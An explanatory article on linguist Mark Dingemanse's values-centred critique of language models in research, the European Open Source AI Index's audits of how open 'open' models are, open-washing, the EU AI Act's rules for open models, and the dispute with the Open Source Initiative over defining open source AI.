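# Mark Dingemanse on open language models, open-washing and the conversational limits of chatbots

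## Who Mark Dingemanse is and why he puts research values before technology

Mark Dingemanse is a linguist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He studies how people converse, and since 2023 he has also examined how open the makers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are about their products. He founded the European Open-Source AI Index with his Radboud colleague Andreas Liesenfeld. The index's website lists him as an associate professor, while his blog lists him as a professor. He led the research programme Elementary Particles of Conversation from 2018 to 2023 and now directs Futures of Language (2024–2029), which the Dutch Research Council funds. It covers both the tools people use in everyday talk and the artificial techniques of language models and voice interfaces.

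Dingemanse started his blog, The Ideophone, in 2007, when he was a new doctoral student. He recalls there that his supervisor called him in, worried that he was giving away his best ideas instead of writing papers. A year later *Science* published one of the posts as a commentary, and the supervisor conceded that blogging could be useful. Dingemanse's argument about research values also began as a post, in December 2025, and became a journal commentary in 2026.

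### How a chatbot is made

A language model is a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first collect training data, which includes web pages, books, computer code and whatever other text they can get. They run this text through the model, which at each point assigns a probability to every word (or fragment of a word) that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that did come next more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since text on the web does both.

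Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls base models "lousy conversationalists" and points out that the public ignored GPT-3 until OpenAI released a version with further training as ChatGPT. In this further training, called instruction tuning, developers train the model to imitate sample answers written by people, then train it again to favor the kind of answer people prefer when they compare pairs. The company usually also gives the deployed chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not see. Dingemanse, in *What makes LLMs so irresistible?*, argues that the chat format and the well-formed replies lead people to credit the system with more agency and intelligence than it has.

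A developer can publish or withhold the product of each of these steps. Some companies only let customers send questions to a model on the company's own servers. Others let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open weight. A few also release the training data, the tuning examples and the code. The difference matters because weights are only numbers, so people who have them can run the model but cannot tell from them how it was made.

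### Values first

Researchers who hear Dingemanse list the harms of language models often ask him whether some use would be acceptable. In *Don't seek permission, center values*, he calls this seeking permission and describes one such exchange. A questioner proposed using a model for a first attempt at a literature review. Others in the room replied that models do not summarise reliably, that they return the average consensus view and leave the reader unaware of what is missing, and that a scholar who stops reading loses a hard-won skill. The questioner then dropped the literature review example, and somebody suggested programming instead. People raised security risks and the loss of programming skill, and were told that this was not the kind of programming meant.

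Dingemanse thinks this game can go on all day because people start with a tool and ask where they may use it. He would start with the standards that make research robust and reproducible, and ask whether each use helps or hinders researchers in meeting them. He takes these standards from the 2018 Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which names honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. The code already binds researchers at his university, Radboud, and he based the university's guidance, *Generative AI and research integrity* (2025), on the same five virtues.

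Dingemanse openly dislikes the large companies' models, but he writes that he rarely suggests banning them, and that when people accuse him of it he asks what made them think so. The approach is meant to give researchers "a matrix for mindful choice" and leave the decision to them.

That modesty is also a limitation, because a matrix does not settle individual cases. Several of the replies about literature reviews were about the quality of the output, and a better model can prove those wrong, but the worries about lost skill and dependence on a vendor would remain however good the output became. One could also answer Dingemanse's question by saying that a tool helps, for instance by catching errors that a scrupulous author missed, but every example in the post is of a tool that hinders.

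### Futrell and Mahowald's case for language models

The commentary responds to Futrell and Mahowald (2026), two linguists who give their colleagues nearly the opposite advice. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, they urge the field to welcome the models as objects of study and sources of ideas. They place themselves between linguists who think language models have no bearing on human language and engineers who think the models have made linguistic theory unnecessary. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries and a reply.

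In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that statistics could not separate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, from the same words in reverse order, because neither had ever occurred. Many linguists wrongly concluded that nobody would get grammar out of the statistics of text. Researchers now test language models' grammar with sentences that differ in a single word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a system that went by the nearest noun would favour "is", and a system that tracked the subject would favour "are". In one such test GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct verb the higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of the singular ones. People get about 85% right.

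GPT-2 might have absorbed many sentences of that type. Ahuja and colleagues therefore trained models on English-like text in which subject and verb always stood side by side, so that the text fitted both rules equally well. The models still tended to make the verb agree with the subject, as people do. Kallini and colleagues, whose group included Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on ordinary English and on versions of it with rules that no human language has, such as a marker exactly four tokens away from the verb. The models learned ordinary English faster.

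Futrell and Mahowald infer from such results that a flexible learner with a mild preference for simple patterns can acquire grammar without having one built in. Children may still have innate knowledge of grammar, but linguists can no longer say that language would be unlearnable without it. There is a precedent in the study of vision, where networks trained only to recognise objects developed edge detectors much like those in the visual cortex. Futrell and Mahowald also think it is out of date to call networks black boxes, because researchers can now alter parts of a network and observe which outputs change. They grant that models need far more text than a child hears, that most of the evidence comes from English, and that none of this replaces linguistic theory.

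### The commentary and the reply

Dingemanse and Cuskley (2026), in *For robust research, center values, not technology*, do not contest these experiments, and they call language models fascinating artifacts that deserve careful study. They object to making the models the centre of a science. In their view that puts all five values at risk at once:

| Value | What it asks of a researcher | How language models threaten it |
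|---|---|---|
| Honesty | To report processes and sources accurately | Companies keep the training data secret |
| Scrupulousness | To be precise and thoughtful at every stage | A smooth interface hides the steps between question and answer |
| Transparency | To work so that others can check and build on the result | Nobody can retrace what happens inside a closed model |
| Independence | To stay free of commercial and political interests | Subscriptions tie research to a vendor |
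| Responsibility | To avoid harm to society and the environment | Training and running the models take a great deal of energy |

The commentary lists the threats in the same order as the values and leaves the pairing to the reader.

Dingemanse and Cuskley's main example is the model text-davinci-002. By their account, thousands of papers published between 2021 and 2023 relied on it because OpenAI offered nominally free access. OpenAI withdrew it in late 2023, and nobody could repeat the work. Ambridge and Blything had used it for a paper arguing that language models do theoretical linguistics better than theoretical linguists. They had to add a note that their replacement model was "less sophisticated at understanding complex tasks". A newer and better model would not solve the problem, because a replication needs the same model, and outsiders tend to know less about the training data, tuning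 and system prompt of each new one.

Secret training data also makes it hard to know what a result means. Court evidence showed that Meta had trained its Llama models on LibGen, a collection of pirated books that includes thousands of works of linguistics. Dingemanse and Cuskley ask the reader to imagine a child who picks up the Russian case system without effort, and then to imagine finding out that someone had trained the child on nearly every description of that system ever written. The feat would be less impressive, and it would tell linguists little about what they want to know, which is whether ordinary exposure to Russian is enough to learn the case system.

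Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept the principle. They quote the commentary's closing sentence on values with approval, and say they recommend language models because they are scientifically useful. They put more emphasis on what academics and non-profits have already done about the problem. The non-profit EleutherAI, with its Pythia models, and the Allen Institute for AI, with OLMo, have published the whole training process, including the data. Another critic had raised the energy demands of data centres, and they reply that many of the models linguists study are small ones that researchers train themselves, at an electricity cost of around 36 cents. More generally, they accuse their critics of treating the research's present limits as permanent.

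Pythia and OLMo are a good answer to Dingemanse and Cuskley's too sweeping remark that training data has been a guarded secret "ever since BERT", Google's 2018 language model. But the reply also helps the commentary's case. The experiments by Ahuja and by Kallini are persuasive because the experimenters chose the training text and knew what was in it. Nobody could run these experiments on a commercial chatbot. To show how good the newest systems are, Futrell and Mahowald report trying a puzzle about the invented word "glart" on ChatGPT and Claude, whose training data they cannot inspect, though they add that they do not generally endorse one-off prompts as a method. The two sides therefore agree on what good practice is but disagree about how common it is, and neither offers a count.

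### Synthetic text in scholarship

Dingemanse applies the same standards to machine-written prose. In an early post, he predicted a web full of "uninformation", plausible text based on earlier plausible text, and added that there had never been a better time to be a scholar. Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs that also preserves his own, later took in a blog with a long series of posts on the pattern "Animals that start with M". Dingemanse wrote that openings like theirs made him suspect the text was generated.

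He also sits on the advisory board of Language Science Press, an open-access publisher of linguistics books. When the board received a query about AI in submissions, he advised the press to take a clear stance. The press's policy lets authors use AI for assistance but not to create content. An author who has a model rephrase every paragraph may find that distinction hard to apply.

Dingemanse is as troubled by AI-generated data as by AI-generated prose. Psychologists collect norms for the age at which people learn particular words, normally by asking people. In what he called a drive-by peer review, Dingemanse attacked a preprint that recommended AI-generated norms, based on English, as especially valuable for languages with few resources. Speakers of those languages would have had no part in producing the norms. He allows that fluent models may be interesting tools for quickly exploring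 meanings and styles, but he fears that the same ease will help people appropriate ideas and erase authorship.

### From values to openness

A researcher who takes the five values seriously and still wants to use a language model has to find out what its maker has released. Repeating a study requires a copy of the model that no company can withdraw, and downloadable weights provide one. If OpenAI had released the weights of text-davinci-002, Ambridge and Blything could have kept using it. But researchers cannot tell from the weights what the model learned from or how human raters shaped its answers, so the weights do not resolve the difficulty in the child and Russian cases. Dingemanse and Cuskley point out that developers of the most widely used models with a reputation for openness typically release the weights and little else. Because researchers cannot learn enough from the word "open"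 alone, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld set out to record which parts of each model its developer has released and which it has withheld.

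## Auditing how open "open" models are

Three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI withdrew its code-writing model Codex with three days' notice. At least 100 research papers had relied on it. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) cited this as a reason to look for open alternatives, and checked how open those alternatives were. Several were little more than front ends to closed models. The survey grew into a public table, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld relaunched in February 2025 as the European Open Source AI Index. They want it to expose open-washing, in which a company claims credit for openness while withholding the information outsiders need to scrutinise its product.

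### How the auditors reach a judgement

For *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) searched the web for systems whose makers market them as open source. For each one, they read only what the maker had published, such as code, papers and licences. An assessor judges the system open, partial or closed on each of 14 dimensions and links to the evidence. Anyone may submit a judgement, but an expert reviews it before it enters the table. Contributors work on GitHub, a site for sharing and revising code. Under the European Open Source AI Index's *Contribution Guidelines*, they should cover every dimension and give their sources.

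The dimensions fall into three groups:

- **Availability (5):** the source code, the base model's training data, the base model's weights, the instruction-tuning data, and the weights of the tuned model.
- **Documentation (6):** documentation of the code, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card (a standard summary of how the makers built and tested the model) and a datasheet (a standard account of how they collected and selected the data).
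- **Access and licensing (3):** an installable software package, an API (a connection through which other programs can query the model), and the licences.

A model scores 1 point for each open dimension, 0.5 for each partial one and 0 for each closed one. All 14 dimensions count equally, and the total determines the model's rank. When they announced the European index, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compared openness to press freedom, for which the World Press Freedom Index also combines several measures. They call openness composite because it has several parts, and gradient because each part comes in degrees.

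### BloomZ and Llama 2

The 2024 paper demonstrates the method on BloomZ, from a large research collaboration called the BigScience Workshop, and Llama 2, from Meta. Both makers called their models open source.

| Dimension | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | For training, tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Base model data | Documented in detail | "A new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
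| Base model weights | Free to download | Behind a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | A named and documented collection | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Tuned weights | Free to download | On request |
| Code documentation | Thorough and maintained | None |
| Architecture | Several papers and a code repository | Less detail, scattered over websites and a preprint |
| Preprint | Several, detailed on data and tuning | One, vague on both |
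| Peer-reviewed paper | Several, including one on carbon footprint | None |
| Model card | Covers architecture and evaluation | Minimal, with nothing on training data |
| Datasheet | Yes | No |
| Package | No | No |
| API | Yes | Behind a sign-up form |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for code, a Responsible AI Licence for weights | Meta's own community licence |

Both licences are meant to limit harmful uses, but they differ on machine-written text. BloomZ's requires users to state that a machine generated the text, while Meta's Llama licence only forbids them to present it as human writing. Posting unlabelled output would therefore break BloomZ's licence but probably not Meta's.

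The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 2* entry gives a reason for all 14 judgements and a link for nine. The other five have no link because they record something missing, such as a datasheet. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that BloomZ has a substantial claim to be open source and that Llama 2 is at best open weight. Dingemanse (2024) concludes that the later Llama 3.1 is also at best open weight.

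### What the weighting does

A developer that opened everything except its two training datasets would earn 12 of 14 points (86%), although researchers still could not find out what the model learned from. If the two data dimensions counted double, the same model would score 12 of 16 (75%). A developer that released only its two sets of model weights would earn at most 2 of 14 points (14%), and counting the data dimensions double would lower that only to 2 of 16 (13%). How the dimensions are weighted therefore matters most near the top of the table, where researchers seeking an open model are likely to look.

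Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted all features equally for simplicity and suggest counting data more heavily where a user needs to know what is in it. They worry more about people reducing openness to one feature. Almost half of the text generators in their survey would count as open if downloadable model weights were enough, but only a handful would if the test were whether instruction-tuning data is shared. They predict that companies will lobby for whichever feature is easiest to provide, and admit that their own comparison of scoring rules could guide that lobbying.

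### Results from 2023 to 2026

The June 2023 survey assessed 15 projects on 13 dimensions. Liesenfeld and colleagues placed two projects at the top, BigScience's release of BloomZ and its sister model mT0, and Open Assistant, whose tuning data came from volunteers. At most half of the projects shared their tuning data, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. Many had built on another developer's base model, so they could not document its training data.

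Reuse also created legal problems. Baize is a set of conversations that ChatGPT generated by talking to itself, and its makers forbade commercial use. The Falcon models incorporated Baize, yet their maker advertised them for "research and commercial utilization".

By 2024 the survey had grown to 40 text generators and six image generators. OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat were the most open text models. Roughly the bottom third offered little beyond their weights, and models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Companies increasingly announced models in blog posts with tables of benchmark results instead of submitting papers for peer review.

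Image generators usually have no instruction tuning, so the auditors replaced the two dimensions covering it with disclosure of watermarking and of how the system filters requests. A maker that plainly states it uses no watermark gets full marks on that dimension, because it measures disclosure, not safety. Stable Diffusion was far more open than the rest, so outsiders could examine its training images, and they found legal problems and deeply troubling content. Companies that keep their data secret avoid such embarrassment, which gives them a reason to continue.

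When the European Open Source AI Index was last updated on 27 August 2026, its list had 123 entries, with no image generators among them. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, was first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. Lumo, an assistant from the internet company Proton, was last. The best-known open-weight families were in the middle or the lower half:

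| Model | Developer | Place out of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS | OpenAI | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 74 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 82 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 86 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 88 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 96 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 118 |

These rankings are less exact than they look. The 2026 index uses only 12 dimensions, which allow just 25 different totals under the 2024 scoring rule, so many of the 123 entries must tie. Long runs of adjacent entries are in reverse alphabetical order, probably because the website sorts ties that way. One run, from XVERSE in 90th place to BitNet in 101st, includes Mistral Large 3. Small revisions can also change a model's rank a lot. DeepSeek V3.2 was 53rd on 9 April and 74th in August, and the Dutch model Fietje rose from 41st to 18th.

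Openness can vary widely between models from the same company. Meta's speech recogniser Omnilingual ASR ranked 16th and its small language model MobileLLM 17th, while Llama 3 ranked 117th. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper ranked 20th and GPT OSS 61st. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Omnilingual ASR* entry, Meta published the weights, the training code and good documentation, but only a small fraction of the training data. The index's *GPT OSS* entry lists weights and a detailed model card, but no data or training code. Two of the three high-ranking models turn speech into text, while the big companies' flagship chat models remain about where the 2024 survey found them.

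Most newly added models rank near the middle because they build on Llama or Mistral, which are not very open themselves. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) noted this when it welcomed YuLan-Mini as an exception. The list also lags behind new releases. OpenUK's July report, *AI Openness* (2026), describes Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, but the August list still has Kimi K2.5.

A high openness ranking does not indicate how capable a model is. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that small, open models are good enough for many ordinary purposes. They may be right, but their survey does not test this.

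### Lumo and Mistral 3

A low score shows that a company has released little. This is open-washing only if the company claimed to be more open than it was, and the scores do not measure claims. The index's team covers companies' claims in separate case reports.

Proton launched Lumo in July 2025 and advertised its code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) found nothing open about it and called it the least open "open" assistant ever added to the index. Proton replied that Lumo was not a model but a service that used open models, including OLMo, which then led the index. Dingemanse left the score unchanged. He found that Proton had published code only for the mobile and web apps, and he compared its claim to Microsoft calling Windows open source because one of its utilities is. Proton had not released Lumo's system prompt or the rules by which it chooses a model for each question.

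Proton was right that a method designed for models fits a service badly, and Dingemanse conceded that Lumo might not be unified enough to belong in the index. But Proton's reply did not justify its advertising, because a user who cannot tell which model answered a question, or under what instructions, gains little from knowing that it might have been OLMo.

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is a more typical case. Liesenfeld (2025) welcomed a powerful European model but accused Mistral of open-washing because it published the weights, kept the training data secret and blurred the difference between open weight and open source. Three months earlier, Dingemanse had credited the index's team with getting Mistral to replace "open source" with "open weights". If both were right, public criticism changed how Mistral described its models only temporarily.

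Liesenfeld also wrote that without documented data, "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". This is too strong for performance, because anyone with the weights can test the model, although they cannot tell whether the answers were in its training data. He added that releases like Mistral's take attention and support away from smaller and more open projects, a complaint also made in the 2024 paper. This is plausible, but a table of what developers released contains no evidence about who lost funding.

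### Weak points in the method

Neither survey reports how often two assessors agree when they judge the same model independently. A second person reviews each judgement, but has already seen the first answer. The "partial" rating also covers everything between a token disclosure and a nearly complete one. The team's own descriptions of Llama 2 differ. The 2024 paper calls Meta's preprint vague about instruction tuning, while the index entry says the preprint gives quite some detail on training from human feedback.

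The public evidence makes up for some of this, because readers can follow the links and propose corrections. For example, they could correct the Omnilingual ASR entry, which wrongly lists the Creative Commons licence CC-BY as approved by the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences.

Equal weighting is harder to defend, because a peer-reviewed paper counts for as much as all the data behind the base model. *Whisper*, for example, is in the top fifth of the European Open Source AI Index. OpenAI published its weights, a preprint, a reviewed paper and a model card, under a permissive licence, but withheld the training code and did not fully document the data. The ranking is reasonable for somebody who wants to run the model and read about it, but misleading for a linguist who needs to know what audio the model was trained on.

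The checks are also weakest for training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that they are "only scraping the surface". Even the most open developers in their survey described their data without sharing it, often with little detail on how they had processed it. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for users of the index, distinguishes four things a developer might disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, or the full dataset. The index accepts any one of them. A list of sources would have revealed that Meta had trained on LibGen, but nobody could retrain a model from it. Blankvoort advises people to check for themselves whether the data is open enough for their purpose. This is sensible, but it leaves them to do much of the checking they might have hoped the index had done.

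The criteria have also changed. The 2023 survey had 13 dimensions, and the 2024 paper added the model card. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld spoke of 15 features in February 2025. By April 2026 the entries showed 12, which didn't include the package or the API. Under the present set, the imaginary developer that withholds only its two datasets would score 10/12, or 83%, down from 86%.

Some definitions changed too, so a model's score can change even if its developer does nothing. In 2024 a Responsible AI Licence like the one on BloomZ's weights could earn full marks, but the rules in the European Open Source AI Index's *main-database* recognise only licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. The 2024 paper gave full marks for base weights only if the training procedure was also open, while the later rules require only open weights.

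The team assesses the largest model in each family, and Blankvoort (2025) explains that the index cannot include every candidate and favours models that stand out. The share of weights-only entries in the index therefore cannot be taken as the share in the whole industry.

### Other measures of openness

In December 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published its own openness ranking. Its *Openness Index Methodology* has six components, each worth up to three points: access to the weights, the licence for the weights, access to the training data, the licence for the data, disclosure of the method, and the licence for the code. The company scores the data for initial training and for later tuning separately, averages the two, and converts the total out of 18 to a score out of 100.

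Data makes up a third of the score, compared with two of the 14 dimensions in the 2024 survey. A developer that opens everything except its data scores at most 67 (12/18), whereas Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's rule gives it 86%. But downloadable weights with an unrestricted licence earn 33 points on their own. Peer review earns no points, while permission for commercial use affects the score throughout, as one might expect from a measure aimed partly at software developers.

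Artificial Analysis (2025) gave no model a score of 100 at launch. It put OLMo first with 89, gave NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 67, and singled out GPT OSS as a model with open weights but minimal disclosure otherwise. The Radboud team also ranks OLMo near the top and GPT OSS far below it. Since the two groups agree on this despite using quite different rules, equal weighting probably does not explain the large gaps in the ranking. They disagree about how desirable a high score is. Artificial Analysis assumes no ideal level of openness, because competition, safety or regulation may justify withholding something. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think open is better than closed in most cases, though they accept that experts should examine some data in private, such as datasets that contain images of child abuse.

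Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues released in 2023, does not let outsiders scrutinise or contest individual data points. The index uses a wide range of indicators, from the resources that go into a model to its eventual uses, and draws partly on interviews. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse insist on published evidence, which avoids this problem but means that they give no credit for anything a company discloses only in conversation.

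The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework covers many of the same dimensions as the 2024 survey but does not combine them into a score. It sorts models into three classes, and a model qualifies for a class only if its developer releases every component on that class's list under a suitable licence. A developer therefore cannot make up for a missing dataset with a paper and a good model card, as it can under a combined score. The drawback is that the framework does not distinguish a model that just misses a class from one that releases few of the required components.

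## The dispute over what counts as open source AI

For software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, approves licences that let anyone use, study, change and share a program's source code, and a program under such a licence is open source. Language models do not fit this definition well, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private. The meaning of the term for AI became a legal question when the European Union exempted open source models from parts of its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

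### The open-washing argument

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that companies benefit from calling their models open source because the label suggests transparency and a willingness to share, and the AI Act relieves them of some legal duties. If a licence is all it takes to earn the label, a company can put an approved licence on the weights, from which outsiders learn the least, and keep everything else private. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse therefore expect companies to lobby for a licence-only test, since a test that covered training data would expose them to scrutiny and lawsuits.

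The paper's evidence is mostly the companies' own announcements. Meta introduced Llama 2 and Llama 3 as open source, Mistral claimed to have "the best open source models", and Alibaba wrote that "we opensource our Qwen series". Most of the surveyed models first appeared through what the paper calls release by blogpost, in which a table of benchmark scores looks like a scientific result but has not been peer reviewed. *Wired* and *Fortune* then called Llama 3 open source in their headlines.

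The announcements show that companies value the label and that journalists repeat it, but not why the companies withhold data. Possible reasons include fear of lawsuits, which the paper mentions, and the wish to stay ahead of competitors. A company could withhold data for either reason and use a popular term loosely without planning to deceive anyone. Its announcement would still mislead readers, so the complaint about open-washing does not depend on motive, though the prediction about lobbying does.

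The paper bases that prediction on an analogy with fair-trade coffee. Fair trade began as a grassroots effort to get farmers and labourers better terms. Within a decade, Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted it as a marketing tool, and sociological research found that companies had co-opted the movement mainly by weakening its standards. The analogy shows how a label can lose its meaning, but one case from another industry does not establish that AI companies will do the same. Fair trade also had standards to weaken, whereas Meta called Llama 2 open source before anyone had agreed on a standard for AI.

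Stefano Maffulli of the OSI offered a closer precedent, Microsoft's "Shared Source" programme of the early 2000s, in a 2024 discussion on the OSI's forum titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. He counts the programme among many attempts to claim the benefits of open source without granting its freedoms. He and Dingemanse disagree about the remedy but agree about why companies want the open source label, which Maffulli thinks has "tremendous market value".

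### What the AI Act requires of open models

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worked from a draft of February 2024. They warned that it would let open models avoid detailed disclosure of their training data and tuning methods, and that their developers would owe only a much vaguer public summary. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives developers of general-purpose models four duties:

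| Duty | Who receives the information | Does it apply to open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Document the training, testing and evaluation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Document the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build on the model | No |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Article 53 names no recipient | Yes |
| Summarise the training content | The public | Yes |

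Developers of open models also need not appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

The paper presented the summary as a light substitute offered to open developers, but the final law requires it from all developers. The documents that open developers are exempt from preparing would not have been public anyway. The exemption therefore doesn't reduce what a linguist can find out about what a model learned from. It mainly affects the AI Office, which enforces these rules and has no ready-made file on an open model to request.

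Article 53 excludes the most powerful models, those with "systemic risks", from the exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes such risks when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while a model normally counts as general-purpose from about 10^23. The exemption is therefore mostly useful for models between the two thresholds, and a leading company's largest model is likely to be above both.

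In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) also took a stricter view of licences than the one the paper had warned about. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission, so Llama should not qualify. A model also does not qualify if people can use it only on the developer's own website and must pay or look at advertisements to do so. The guidelines do allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, which may leave room for a licence like BloomZ's.

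In one respect the fear came true. A developer can qualify for the exemption by releasing the model's weights under a suitable licence, with information about its architecture and use, but without revealing anything about the training data. The preamble to the Act describes such a release as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness". Two paragraphs later in the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 104* says that an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the data, and gives this as the reason for keeping the summary mandatory. EU law thus counts weights-only models as open and relies on the summary to compensate for the missing information about their training data.

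So far the Act offers only modest legal relief, which weakens the claim that it gives companies a strong incentive to open-wash. But Sachiko Muto, chair of the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, wrote in OpenUK's July 2026 report that a planned revision of the EU's procurement rules might give open source a legally binding preference. The label could then help companies win public contracts, which would give them far more reason to argue over its definition.

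### How the public summaries turned out

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby hard over the template for the summary, because so much would depend on what counted as "sufficiently detailed". The European Commission published the template in July 2025, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". In the six-page form, developers state which public and private datasets they used, what they collected from websites, whether they used customers' data or machine-generated text, and how they removed illegal content. They should also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they crawled. In *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it was unclear whether this meant 10 percent overall or 10 percent for each type of content.

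The duty applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not impose fines for another year, and developers of older models have until August 2027. At first the large companies ignored it. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Blankvoort also writes for the openness index, so their study is not entirely independent of Dingemanse's work.

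Enforcement led to more published summaries. Days after it began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December the lab had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, and listed another 46 models that it believed should have one. Almost no Chinese developers had published summaries in August, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had. The prospect of a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, probably contributed to the increase.

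The summaries are often poor. The lab grades each one for transparency (how fully and clearly it gives the required information) and usefulness (whether a copyright holder, for example, could act on it). Pleias, a small company that trains only on permissively licensed text, got an A+ for both with its Baguettotron and Monad models. The Swiss model Apertus, second in the openness index, got an A and an A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Mistral Large 3 two Cs, and DeepSeek-V4 two D+s. The lab could not find a summary for GPT OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Astra, a closed model, thus scored higher on transparency than the open-weight models from Mistral and DeepSeek, which supports the paper's claim that published weights are a bad guide to openness about data.

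In August the lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although developers are supposed to list them in the template. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version they had used. A newspaper therefore could not find out whether a model had been trained on its articles.

According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, assessors score each summary on 242 points, which they have weighted by judgement, and assume that the developer's statements are correct unless the document contradicts itself. An A+ therefore means that the developer filled in the form well, not that anyone has checked the data. A low grade is not a legal finding, though the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

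Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were thus wrong about how much the exemption would excuse, but right that companies would meet a vague requirement with vague documents. The grades cannot show whether lobbying weakened the template.

### The disagreement with the Open Source Initiative

The OSI released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Shortly before the release, Barker (2024), who writes about open source software, objected that the definition would not require developers to publish their training data. They would have to provide only "data information", which drafts described as enough detail for somebody to recreate a substantially equivalent system.

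Earlier that year, Dingemanse had argued on the OSI's forum for a definition that requires developers to release the data itself. He pointed out that Mistral could release a model's weights under a standard open licence and still leave users unable to study how it had made the model.

Maffulli replied with the case of Pythia, a model EleutherAI had trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The Pile later went offline after a copyright complaint. If open source AI required the data, Pythia might have lost its open source status although nobody had changed the model. Another participant pointed out that a preprocessed copy was still available. Somebody else added that in Japan it may be legal to train on such a collection but not to distribute it. Maffulli also saw little use for the data, because retraining a model is expensive and never produces an identical copy.

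The copyright problem is serious because a developer cannot promise to keep publishing text that belongs to other people. The point about retraining is weaker because, as Dingemanse answered, auditors and scientists want to read the data, which they can do without retraining the model.

They also disagreed about whether openness comes in degrees. Maffulli held that open source is a yes-or-no matter, and that by scoring degrees of openness Dingemanse was "playing exactly into the hands of the open washers", because any company can then claim to be somewhat open. The OSI takes the same position in *There are no "Degrees of Open"*, which compares openness to freedom, something people either have or don't. In reply, Dingemanse quoted his paper's argument that a licence and its definition form "a single pressure point", which means lobbyists need to weaken only that one test.

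Part of the dispute arises because the OSI looks at what people may do with a system, while Dingemanse looks at how much they can find out about it. A licence either permits commercial use or does not, but how much a developer reveals is a matter of degree. BloomZ fails the OSI's test because its licence restricts harmful uses. Dingemanse accepted that, but he still wanted to keep track of models like it because researchers and teachers can learn so much from them.

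A yes-or-no test can also be strict. In the OSI's preliminary reviews, Pythia and OLMo seemed likely to pass, while Llama, Mistral, Grok and Falcon seemed likely to fail because their developers shared too little about their data. The EU's test is also binary, but it does not cover data. How much a company can withhold and still call its model open depends more on what a test covers than on whether the result is graded or pass-fail.

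A law that uses a graded score needs a cutoff, because a developer either owes the AI Office documentation or does not. Dingemanse conceded on the forum that regulation probably needs the kind of clarity the OSI wants, and the 2024 paper suggests that regulators could set a cutoff on its scale. Companies would then lobby over the cutoff and the weight of each dimension. Under the paper's equal weighting, for example, a developer that withheld only its two training datasets would still pass a cutoff of 80%.

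Lawmakers could avoid this by using the separate judgements without adding them up. For instance, they could excuse a developer from documenting its training for the AI Office only if it had already published the same information. Companies would still lobby, but each success would gain them just one exemption.

### The safety objection

Some companies say they withhold details for safety. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider this mostly "a thinly disguised attempt" to obscure the harm that models already do and to avoid legal trouble over training data. Here too they have little direct evidence of motive, and a company may well worry about both lawsuits and safety.

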